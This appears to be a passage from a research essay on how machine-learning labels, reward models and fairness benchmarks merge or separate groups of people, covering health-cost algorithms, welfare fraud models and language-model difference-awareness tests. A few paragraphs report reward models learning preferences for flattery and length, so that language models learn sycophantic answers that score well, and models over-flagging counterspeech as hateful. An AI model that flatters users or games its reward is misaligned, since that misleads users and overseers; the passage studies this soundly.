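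Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race as a cause. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers can put randomly chosen names on job applications and test whether employers respond to the race a name suggests. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people disagree about what perceiving race consists of.

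The reply by Kusner and colleagues works for narrow questions. For example, an employer who rejects an application because of the name on it has discriminated, whatever race is. The reply works less well for the law-school model, which has to estimate how a student's whole education would have differed if the student had been of another race. The objection is therefore strongest when the counterfactual changes the most about a person's life.

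Garg and colleagues point out that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity, so the objection doesn't apply to them directly. But their hard cases arise for a similar reason. "Gay" became an insult and "straight" did not because the two groups have had different social positions. Swapping the words leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged but doesn't preserve the social facts that make it hurtful.

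### Which effects of the attribute are legitimate

Path-specific fairness requires invariance only along some of the routes by which an attribute affects a decision. Suppose the benefits office uses a model to decide which claimants to visit at home. A disabled claimant who has difficulty traveling gets a visit. If she hadn't been disabled, she would have traveled easily and received no visit, so full counterfactual fairness forbids the office from treating her differently, even though she needs different treatment.

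A path-specific rule can allow the effect of disability that runs through difficulty traveling and forbid the rest, such as a caseworker's prejudice. Let M(a) be the difficulty a claimant has when the attribute is a. The rule requires

Ŷ(a, M(a)) = Ŷ(a', M(a))

The attribute changes from a to a', but the difficulty keeps its actual value. A claimant who has the same difficulty for another reason, such as a broken leg, must therefore receive the same decision. This partly answers the constitutive objection by focusing on particular routes that people can identify and sometimes test, but it still requires a model of what happens when the attribute changes.

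It also requires someone to decide which routes are legitimate. In the law-school example, a school that considers entrance-exam scores a fair measure of ability may use them even though race affects them, but a school that thinks the scores reflect unequal schooling should not. Data can help estimate how much of the effect of race runs through the scores, but cannot establish whether that effect is fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal methods on the grounds that they make such assumptions explicit. This is an advantage over methods that hide them, although an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

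### Reward models and who decides what is irrelevant

Developers now apply similar requirements to language models. After a model has learned to predict text, they often train it further with a reward model, which scores its answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so it can pick up irrelevant preferences, such as for long answers or flattery. The language model then learns to produce whatever scores well.

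In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to ignore answer length, flattery and demographic attributes by penalizing differences in the distributions of scores. To test the method on flattery, they created training data in which "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model gave answers they counted as flattering on 93% of test prompts. This fell to 63% when they applied the penalty to all answers together, and to 20% when they applied it to preferred and rejected answers separately.

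However, the users in these prompts suggested the correct answer, so telling them they were right was accurate. The experiment shows that training can make a reward model ignore a phrase, but it doesn't show that the model can distinguish flattery from honest agreement.

The researchers decided what should count as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that the "true" causes in their method are those its user believes to be true. Their discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.058, but one of the test questions asked whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant, and any effect of age counted as discrimination. Many people would agree that an effect of race is discrimination, but age is more debatable because it can affect how long a patient benefits from the kidney.

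The length of an answer is sometimes relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study of two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found a similar trade-off in two other length corrections, though its own method largely avoided it. A blanket invariance to length can therefore remove information that some users need.

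In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) ask designers to separate "sensitive" attributes, which must not influence the reward, from a single "unrestricted" attribute, which may. A tutoring system, for instance, may adapt its advice to a student's age but not gender. The paper's version of counterfactual fairness requires only that sensitive groups with the same value of the unrestricted attribute have equal average preference probabilities. Fawkes and Evans proved that independence conditions of this kind can't guarantee invariance for individuals.

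Developers can also delegate the judgment to another AI model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse on each one. To teach the reward model to ignore other differences, they paired two answers with an unrelated question and labeled them a tie. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4% over a strong alternative. But if the language model leaves a morally important attribute off its list, the reward model gets no examples designed to show that it matters.

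Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) take the most selective approach in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and labeled each pair by whether the difference mattered to a correct answer. They wrote the labeling policy with experts in the relevant fields, and trained the model to be consistent only on pairs where the difference did not matter.

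Demir and colleagues first found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The reward model contributed to this gap by giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They therefore rewrote each answer to refer to the person in the other prompt, for example by changing "she" to "he", and scored the answers to both prompts against the same prompt. They then used a penalty to reduce any difference between the average scores. They report that this made treatment more consistent while preserving quality, and that the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

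Comparing scores avoids penalizing harmless changes of wording, but equal averages can hide unequal treatment. If every answer to women scores 5, while half the answers to men score 2 and half score 8, the averages match. Two answers can also score equally well while recommending different things, such as an appointment with a nurse for a woman and with a specialist for a man. The method also depends on the labels, and a wrong label would train the model to ignore a difference it should take into account. An engineer extending the method to age or disability would need a new policy on when those attributes matter.

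## Labels and categories that merge different people

Whoever chooses what a model should predict also decides which people it may treat as alike. The coarsest representation sufficient for predicting a label merges everyone who has the same probabilities for that label. Changing the label therefore changes which people it merges, even if the inputs and training method stay the same.

Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Patients who see doctors regularly cost the insurer $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, and patients who struggle to get appointments cost $1,500.

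| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Access to doctors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | Regular | $6,000 |
| Ben | 4 | Poor | $6,000 |
| Carla | 4 | Regular | $8,000 |

A model that forecasts cost perfectly gives Ana and Ben the same score and ranks Carla above them. A model that forecasts the number of illnesses perfectly gives Ben and Carla the same score and ranks Ana below them. Both models are error-free on their own labels, so the insurer can't choose between the labels by testing accuracy.

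### Cost in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used each patient's diagnoses, medications and past costs from insurance claims, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

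The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

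The score was still roughly calibrated for cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical barriers to care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients as possible reasons for the lower spending.

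The raw data still contained the missing distinction, since the claims included diagnoses. To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
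| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model also did reasonably well at finding patients who ranked high on the other two labels, so any of the three might have seemed sensible. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the label changed from cost to illness.

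The hospital's program enrolled 1.3% of the sample. If it had filled those places by predicted cost, 17.2% of the people enrolled would have been Black, compared with 29.2% if it had used predicted illness. The study's better-known figures, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, measure the size of the disparity, not the effect of a new label. They come from a different simulation, which replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

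Doctors made the final enrollment decisions and could see information from patients' records as well as the score, so they could have restored much of the distinction themselves. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black. The group the doctors enrolled was 19.2% Black, close to the 18.3% that random choice at each level would have produced. People with access to the original records may therefore still fail to distinguish between patients who share a score.

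The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of illnesses also merges different people by ignoring severity. It ranks a patient with three mild conditions as sicker than one whose only condition is severe kidney failure. The count also measures need, but the program is meant to help patients who would benefit from it. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, which may be false for a patient whose illness coordination cannot improve.

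### People who did well because someone helped them

A label can also merge people whose outcomes were the same for different reasons. Suppose a child-welfare office wants to know which families it can safely leave without help. One kind of family has a 13% chance of another report of neglect, with or without help. Another kind has a 40% chance without help and a 10% chance with it. Social workers have helped 90% of this second kind, so its recorded rate is also 13% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%).

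A model trained on the records may merge the two kinds of family, because both have a 13% rate. If the office then stops helping everyone who scores below 20%, the risk for the second kind rises to 40%. The records are accurate, but they describe what happened under the office's past decisions.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. Let T be 1 if a family received help and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be the outcome it would have had without help. The office needs E[Y(0)|X], the expected outcome without help for a family with record X, but ordinary training estimates E[Y|X], the expected recorded outcome. Under certain conditions, training only on families that received no help solves the problem, because

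E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y|X, T = 0]

In the example, this gives 13% for one kind of family and 40% for the other. The column that recorded who received help already contained the information needed to separate them.

The equation requires that some families with each kind of record went without help and that, among families with the same record, the decision to help was unrelated to their risk. If social workers helped the families whose callers sounded most frightened, and nobody recorded how the callers sounded, the families without help were probably safer than their records suggest. The repaired model would still underestimate the risk for the families that got help.

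Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with this problem when asked to build a risk model. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a task in child welfare, health care or employment, along with a list of the columns and ten example rows. The table shows the results for requests that didn't hint at the problem. Its last column counts the newer models' answers that mentioned the problem but supplied code that didn't solve it.

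| Setting | Correct code, six earlier models | Correct code, five newer models | Mentioned but not solved, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 57% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 14% |

In one child-welfare answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explained that its code predicted risk under past screening practices rather than risk without services. A careful reader would have learned that the predictive model was unsuitable, but someone who only ran the code would not have. When the request named the right target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the answers contained correct code. The newer language models nearly always wrote correct code when given just a plain description of how the decision affects the outcome.

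Such models may increasingly choose the label. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts used the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor. Their own study examined generated code rather than systems in use, so it shows that the mistake is easy to make but does not measure how many families or patients it has harmed.

### A grading scale that left out some causes of pain

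People also merge cases when they design a scale. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. This standard scale dates from the 1950s and came from studies of white British patients. Two knees with the same grade count as equally damaged, even if one has a painful feature that the scale ignores.

In a group of 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, Black patients reported more pain than other patients, by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. The rest of the gap may have come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from physical damage that the grade missed and that was more common among Black patients.

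Researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain using only the X-ray. The network also learned to predict the standard grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, but its main label came from patients instead of doctors. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the racial gap in reported pain fell to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% of the original gap. The score also accounted for 32% of the gap between lower-income and other patients, compared with 16% for the standard grade, and 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8% for the grade.

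The network's score predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. Networks can recognize a patient's race from X-rays, but learning that Black patients report more pain could not explain an improvement within groups. At least some of the distinction missing from the grade must therefore have been visible in the images.

Recovering the distinction took diverse training data as well as a new label. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

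The difference could affect who receives surgery. Under a simulated rule that requires both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify if doctors measured damage by the grade, and 22% if they measured it by the network's score. It is unknown whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not identify which features the network relied on.

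A network trained only to reproduce the standard grade might still encode the difference between two knees that doctors grade alike, but its predicted grades would not reflect it. A hospital that automated the grading would reproduce the doctors' omission, and the network would show excellent accuracy when compared with the doctors' grades.

### One diagnosis for treated and untreated patients

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied labels that cover several medically different groups. They call the problem hidden stratification, and it can go unnoticed because a model's average accuracy mostly reflects the larger groups.

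A serious example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped in the chest. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, but both have the same label in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays.

A network trained on this collection detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. The researchers had a radiologist mark which test patients had drains, and the AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. A hospital that used the network to find urgent cases would have been most likely to miss the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

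Here the label merged the two groups, but the network did not become invariant to the difference. It probably learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax because this gave the right answer in most cases. Training on this label never penalized it for treating a sign of treatment as a sign of disease. Merging people under one label can therefore make a model either ignore a difference between them or respond to it in the wrong way.

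The network's representation also still partly distinguished patients with drains from those without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax X-rays by the network's last internal features before its output. In the group with more errors, 17% of patients had drains, compared with 84% in the group with fewer. The radiologist's marks revealed the failure, but fixing it would require training the network to find pneumothorax in patients without drains, and the training images would need marks too.

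Merging different cases under one label matters less in some settings than in others. A network trained to label bone X-rays as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal implants but only 0.76 for those showing joint wear. The researchers considered this gap unlikely to affect patients, since such wear is rarely an important or unexpected finding. In a study of hip fractures, a network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to need help finding.

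Researchers still treat hidden stratification as a problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical models fail often don't correspond to anything in the patients' records. Searching the model's features for such groups is also difficult. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls this difficulty a paradox, because training pushes networks to become invariant to the details that may distinguish the groups.

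### Fraud and honest mistakes

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model learned from the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken the rules, but the model's label did not separate deliberate cheating from honest mistakes.

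Such mistakes are easy to make because Dutch law requires recipients to report small changes in their finances or living situation immediately, and the city acknowledged that many do not understand the process. In a reconstruction of the model by Lighthouse Reports, people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well. One explanation is that people who struggle with Dutch make more mistakes on forms and the model learned to associate poor Dutch with fraud. But Lighthouse Reports did not receive the labels for individual people, so it could not determine how much of the gap came from honest mistakes and how much from how the city had chosen whom to investigate.

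Rotterdam said it wanted to detect changes quickly and adjust people's payments. The label is defensible for that purpose, since an incorrect payment needs correcting whatever its cause. But the distinction between deliberate and accidental violations matters once the city treats people as suspects. Some investigations included home visits at which officials reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. The case resembles the invented benefits office, whose code was good enough for reminders but not for sanctions. To restore the distinction, investigators would have to record whether each violation was deliberate, which is harder to establish than whether a payment was wrong.

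According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the British Department for Work and Pensions trained a fraud model to predict whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, a label that covered both intentional fraud and unintentional error. Journalists later found that the model made systematically more errors for some age and disability groups.

Rotterdam's model also merged people by design, before any learning. Caseworkers could write general comments about a recipient, but the system converted any comment to 1 and a blank field to 0. "Shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" therefore became the same input. The caseworkers had recorded the difference, but the conversion guaranteed that the model couldn't learn it from this field, just as if the column were missing. A learned invariance isn't guaranteed in this way. Caseworkers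 weren't told in their manual that the model would use their comments.

After the conversion, a blank field also affected the score. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the missing comments slightly raised the score of a typical migrant profile. The effect was small compared with that of the language variables.

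Separate codes for favorable and unfavorable comments would have restored the distinction but might not have made the model fairer. Caseworkers' opinions made up 54 of its 315 inputs, and some concerned a person's clothing or makeup. A model that used the content of these opinions could have reproduced the caseworkers' prejudices more faithfully. The city could have removed the comments, which would have made the model invariant to whether a caseworker had written anything. It revised the choice of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, but no later version encoded what the comments said.

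Lighthouse Reports also studied Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer welfare model. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy". This label came from past casework, and the city admitted it was open to subjective interpretation. In an early test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training examples by label and nationality, and most of this gap disappeared.

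In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved it that November. The cause of the reversal is unclear, and it may not be the label. But giving some examples more weight could not have separated applications with real errors from those a caseworker had merely found suspicious, because both had the same label.

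Controlled experiments also suggest that labels deserve at least as much attention as the composition of the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared wrongly changing a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative with including fewer of the group's members. The wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more, mainly because models trained on them identified fewer of the group's actual positive cases.

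### Measurement error or invariance

Many researchers would describe these cases as failures of measurement. Zhang and Coston cite work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach on how a recorded quantity can fail to represent the concept it stands for, and by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas on how organizations turn vague goals into prediction targets. On this view, the hospital algorithm predicted what its makers chose, but they chose the wrong target, so calling the result an invariance would add nothing. Consistent with this view, Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can correct label bias by changing the label, without new statistical methods for removing race from a model's predictions.

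The objection is right about where most of these repairs should begin, and right that the cases provide little evidence about what training erases inside a model. Obermeyer and colleagues studied scores, the knee researchers compared a network with a human grading scale, and the chest X-ray network's features still partly separated treated patients from untreated ones. None of these studies shows that a learned representation had completely lost a morally relevant distinction.

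But a label can merge people harmfully even when it is measured correctly. The benefits office could record every missed appointment correctly. The child-welfare records were also accurate, and Zhang and Coston distinguish decision dependency from the measurement error that proxies introduce. In both cases the label measures something real, but people with the same label differ in ways that should affect the decision.

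The two descriptions also lead to different checks. Someone who suspects a measurement error asks whether the model predicts the right quantity. Coston proposes a statistical test for this, which compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts something it shouldn't be measuring. If L is the model's loss after calibration for each outcome, the model passes when there is good evidence that

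E[L_unacceptable] > E[L_acceptable] for every acceptable outcome

In an admissions example, the test supported the claim that a model predicted success better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. A welfare agency could use the test to check whether its model predicts deliberate fraud better than it predicts honest error, but only if someone had already determined which cases in a sample were fraud and which were error.

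Whether a new label is enough to fix a suspected invariance depends on which people share a code and at what stage they came to share it. The hospital algorithm's makers could switch labels because its inputs still contained diagnoses. If they had kept only the cost scores, they would have had to go back to the insurance claims. In Rotterdam, even a perfect label for deliberate fraud would have left the model unable to tell a favorable comment from an unfavorable one.

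## Language models that treat groups or utterances alike

Under US law, a clothing store that bans its staff from wearing headwear may apply the rule to a job applicant's baseball cap, but it generally has to make an exception for a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A language model that treated the two alike would give the store bad legal advice. Similarly, people may use a slur to insult someone, quote an insult or greet a friend, and a model that responds only to the word will treat all three uses alike.

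### Measuring difference awareness

Difference awareness is a model's ability to treat groups differently where the context justifies it. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) measured it with multiple-choice questions. Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. The right answer is one of the two groups in half the questions and the third option in the rest.

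In one example, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the question is who was unable to understand the discussion. On BBQ, an older benchmark, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information, so the wheelchair should make no difference. Wang and colleagues instead ask which assumption would be more harmful, and their answer is the one about the man in the wheelchair, because it matches a stereotype. The wheelchair matters only to the second question, so a model with a fixed invariance to disability can't get both right.

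For the questions where the difference matters, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it treats the groups alike. For the other questions, let D and E be the number of times it picks the first or the second group, and F the number of times it correctly treats them alike. The two measures are

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

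CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also singles out a group where it shouldn't. Both range from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores one third on each.

The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions of each kind.

| Model | A | B | C | D + E | F | DiffAware | CtxtAware | All answers correct |
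|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 99 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 59.5% |
| Eager | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 50% |

Either CtxtAware or DiffAware can be misleading on its own. The cautious model has the best CtxtAware although it misses 80 of the 100 real differences, and the eager model has the best DiffAware although it names a group almost every time.

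### Older tests that a group-blind model can pass

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them rewarded models for ignoring group membership. One counts it as bias if a model's advice on whether to go on a date with someone depends on that person's age or gender.

They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four test knowledge of the religions of different countries, the makeup of US occupations, US discrimination law, and which religious groups have a reasonable claim to asylum. The other four depend on value judgments about harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action, and cultural appropriation.

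The researchers tested ten models between September and December 2024, so the systems are now about two years old. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on two popular older tests, scoring 0.95 or higher, but seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure in the new benchmarks. Across all ten models, those with better general knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Developers sometimes add an instruction such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Wang and colleagues tried four such prompts on three of the larger models, and nearly all of them lowered DiffAware. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models more willing to grant asylum to one group than to deny it to both. The prompts also caused factual errors. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation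 would answer, after such a prompt, that neither sex was. The model could evidently retrieve the fact, so the prompt had kept it from using the distinction but had not erased it.

These scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B under 22 combinations of prompts and reports that its DiffAware score on the affirmative-action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83, even after averaging over repeated runs. A single score is therefore weak evidence about what a model can distinguish. Comparing prompts on the same model is more informative because it shows how the wording changes the score.

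### Asking first whether the difference matters

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed in October that models can often recognize relevant differences but answer an easier question instead. Psychologists call this heuristic substitution when people do it. On their account, models treat everyone the same instead of working out whether a group difference matters and what follows from it.

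To discourage the shortcut, they had the model state whether group membership is relevant in the situation before choosing an answer. They tested this two-step method on the four value-based benchmarks with ten models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They compared it with four other prompts: the plain question, a request to reconsider the answer, definitions of the two principles, and two worked examples from the same benchmark. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

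The table gives the DiffAware scores of GPT-5.6-Luna. The middle column averages its scores across three follow-up prompts. Two of these prompts included an instruction to avoid bias, and the third only repeated the question.

| Benchmark | Plain question | Asked to reconsider | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Harmful phrases | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Affirmative action | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
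| Cultural appropriation | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The problem that Wang and colleagues found in 2024 therefore persists in a much newer model.

A higher DiffAware score doesn't always mean better judgment. On affirmative action, the two-step method gave all ten models their highest DiffAware scores, but eight of them answered only about 50% to 55% of all the questions correctly, close to the 50% scored by the eager model in the invented table. GPT-5.6-Luna's overall accuracy fell from 60% when it was asked plainly to 52% with two steps. The reported figures imply that its accuracy on questions where the groups should be treated alike fell from about 44% to 14%.

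The two-step method did better on harmful assumptions, where overall accuracy rose for all ten models, and on harmful phrases, where it rose for eight. But across the four benchmarks, giving the models two worked examples led to slightly higher overall accuracy than the two-step method.

Zhang and colleagues found that much of the error now occurred in the first step, classifying whether group membership was relevant. It was relevant in exactly half the questions, but Meta's Llama-3-8B labeled it relevant in at least 98.9% of questions on every benchmark. GPT-5.6-Luna labeled it relevant in 97% of the affirmative-action questions but only 11% of those on cultural appropriation.

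The researchers then replaced the model's first answer with the correct one. This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's overall accuracy on affirmative action from 52% to 86%, so the model could act on the distinction once told where to draw it. On harmful assumptions and harmful phrases, correct and incorrect first answers led to similar results. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B even scored higher on DiffAware for harmful assumptions with incorrect first answers (0.69) than with correct ones (0.59). A better first answer would therefore not be enough to improve every kind of decision.

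### Evidence from inside the models

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two principles inside seven open models. For each question, they told the model that group membership was relevant, then that it was not, and recorded which neurons changed most. They then switched off the top 100 in each layer and retested the models on affirmative action.

Switching off the neurons linked to difference lowered the models' scores by 14.2 percentage points on questions where the groups should be treated differently. Switching off the neurons linked to equal treatment lowered scores by 20.4 points on the other questions. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered scores by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively. When the models weren't told which principle applied, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the difference neurons in over 70% of situations in six of the seven models.

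The equal-treatment sets were also 11% smaller on average, and their neurons were more often active together. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that equal treatment is a simple, easily triggered shortcut that displaces a distinction the model also represents.

That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish all of it. The researchers found the neurons by telling the models which principle to apply. The neurons may therefore help a model follow that instruction without helping it notice, unprompted, that a group difference is relevant. The first-step errors suggest that noticing the difference is often harder than following the instruction.

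### Why more differentiation brings unwarranted differences

Telling models to avoid bias may make them ignore real differences between groups. Wang and colleagues tried three prompts that instead encouraged models to recognize these differences, including one that explained that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. DiffAware scores rose on the value-based benchmarks, but CtxtAware scores generally fell.

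A general instruction of this kind only makes the model more likely to name a group, without specifying which differences matter. Suppose a model names a group whenever the evidence that the difference matters passes some cut-off. With a strict cut-off, it names the right group in 30 of 100 cases where it should name one, and also names a group in 5 of 100 cases where it shouldn't. DiffAware is then 0.30 and CtxtAware is 30/35, or 0.86. A looser cut-off might raise those counts to 80 and 50 without making the model any better at distinguishing the two kinds of case. DiffAware would rise to 0.80, while CtxtAware would fall to 80/130, or 0.62.

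A model can improve on both measures only by getting better at separating cases where a difference matters from cases where it doesn't, and this sometimes happens. With the two-step method, GLM-5.1's DiffAware score on harmful phrases rose from 0.13 to 0.65 while its CtxtAware score stayed at 0.99. But the two kinds of case are easier to tell apart in that benchmark than they usually are in real conversations. The model compares two versions of an offensive remark when the difference matters, and otherwise compares harmless sentences about two people, such as a comedian and a singer.

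### Whose values the benchmarks contain

Some answers that many people would defend count as wrong in the value-based benchmarks. In the affirmative-action benchmark, the right answer is to make an extra effort for a minority group if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and the group's share of the job is less than three quarters of its share of the workforce. Someone who opposes all group preferences in hiring would answer that no group needs extra effort, and would score zero on DiffAware even if they knew exactly how underrepresented each group was.

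The cultural-appropriation questions raise the same difficulty. One question is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet, a Native American headdress, in a costume contest with a cash prize. The expected answer is a white American rather than a member of the Lakota tribe, but some people think anyone may wear anything to a costume party.

Wang and colleagues reply that tests requiring identical treatment also embed values, usually without stating them. They state the value behind each of their own benchmarks, let users choose the ones they accept, and advise against averaging the eight scores. A user who rejects affirmative action can still want to know what a model recommends. They tried to avoid the most disputed cases of cultural appropriation. For example, they ask whether a Hindu or a Christian should get a paid invitation to speak about their personal experience of yoga's religious side,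 rather than who may teach yoga.

This answers the charge that the benchmarks covertly assume a political position. But it doesn't justify calling every disagreement a lack of awareness, since a low score can reflect either a missed difference or a different view of what the difference requires. The factual benchmarks avoid this ambiguity, because whether women are overrepresented in an occupation doesn't depend on what anyone thinks employers should do about it.

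Another limitation of the affirmative-action benchmark is that all the questions for which equal treatment is correct concern jobs that pay less than 0.85 times the median wage. A model could therefore tell the two kinds of question apart by pay alone, without any information about representation.

### Using and mentioning hateful words

Online platforms use language models and simpler classifiers to remove abusive posts. The same words can be harmful or harmless depending on what the speaker does with them. Philosophers distinguish using a word, as in "bananas have a peel", from mentioning it, as in "'bananas' has seven letters". People who oppose hatred often have to mention hateful claims to reject them, a practice researchers call counterspeech.

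Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could distinguish using language from mentioning it. GPT-4 misread 20% of replies to hate speech as using the hateful language they mentioned. When asked to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies. On hate speech and misinformation combined, it flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5% of the others.

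A prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of counterspeech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged as hateful from 8.9% to 1.6%. The share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The text therefore contained enough information to separate most cases, and the model could use it when told what to look for. GPT-4 is an old model, so these error rates may not hold for current models.

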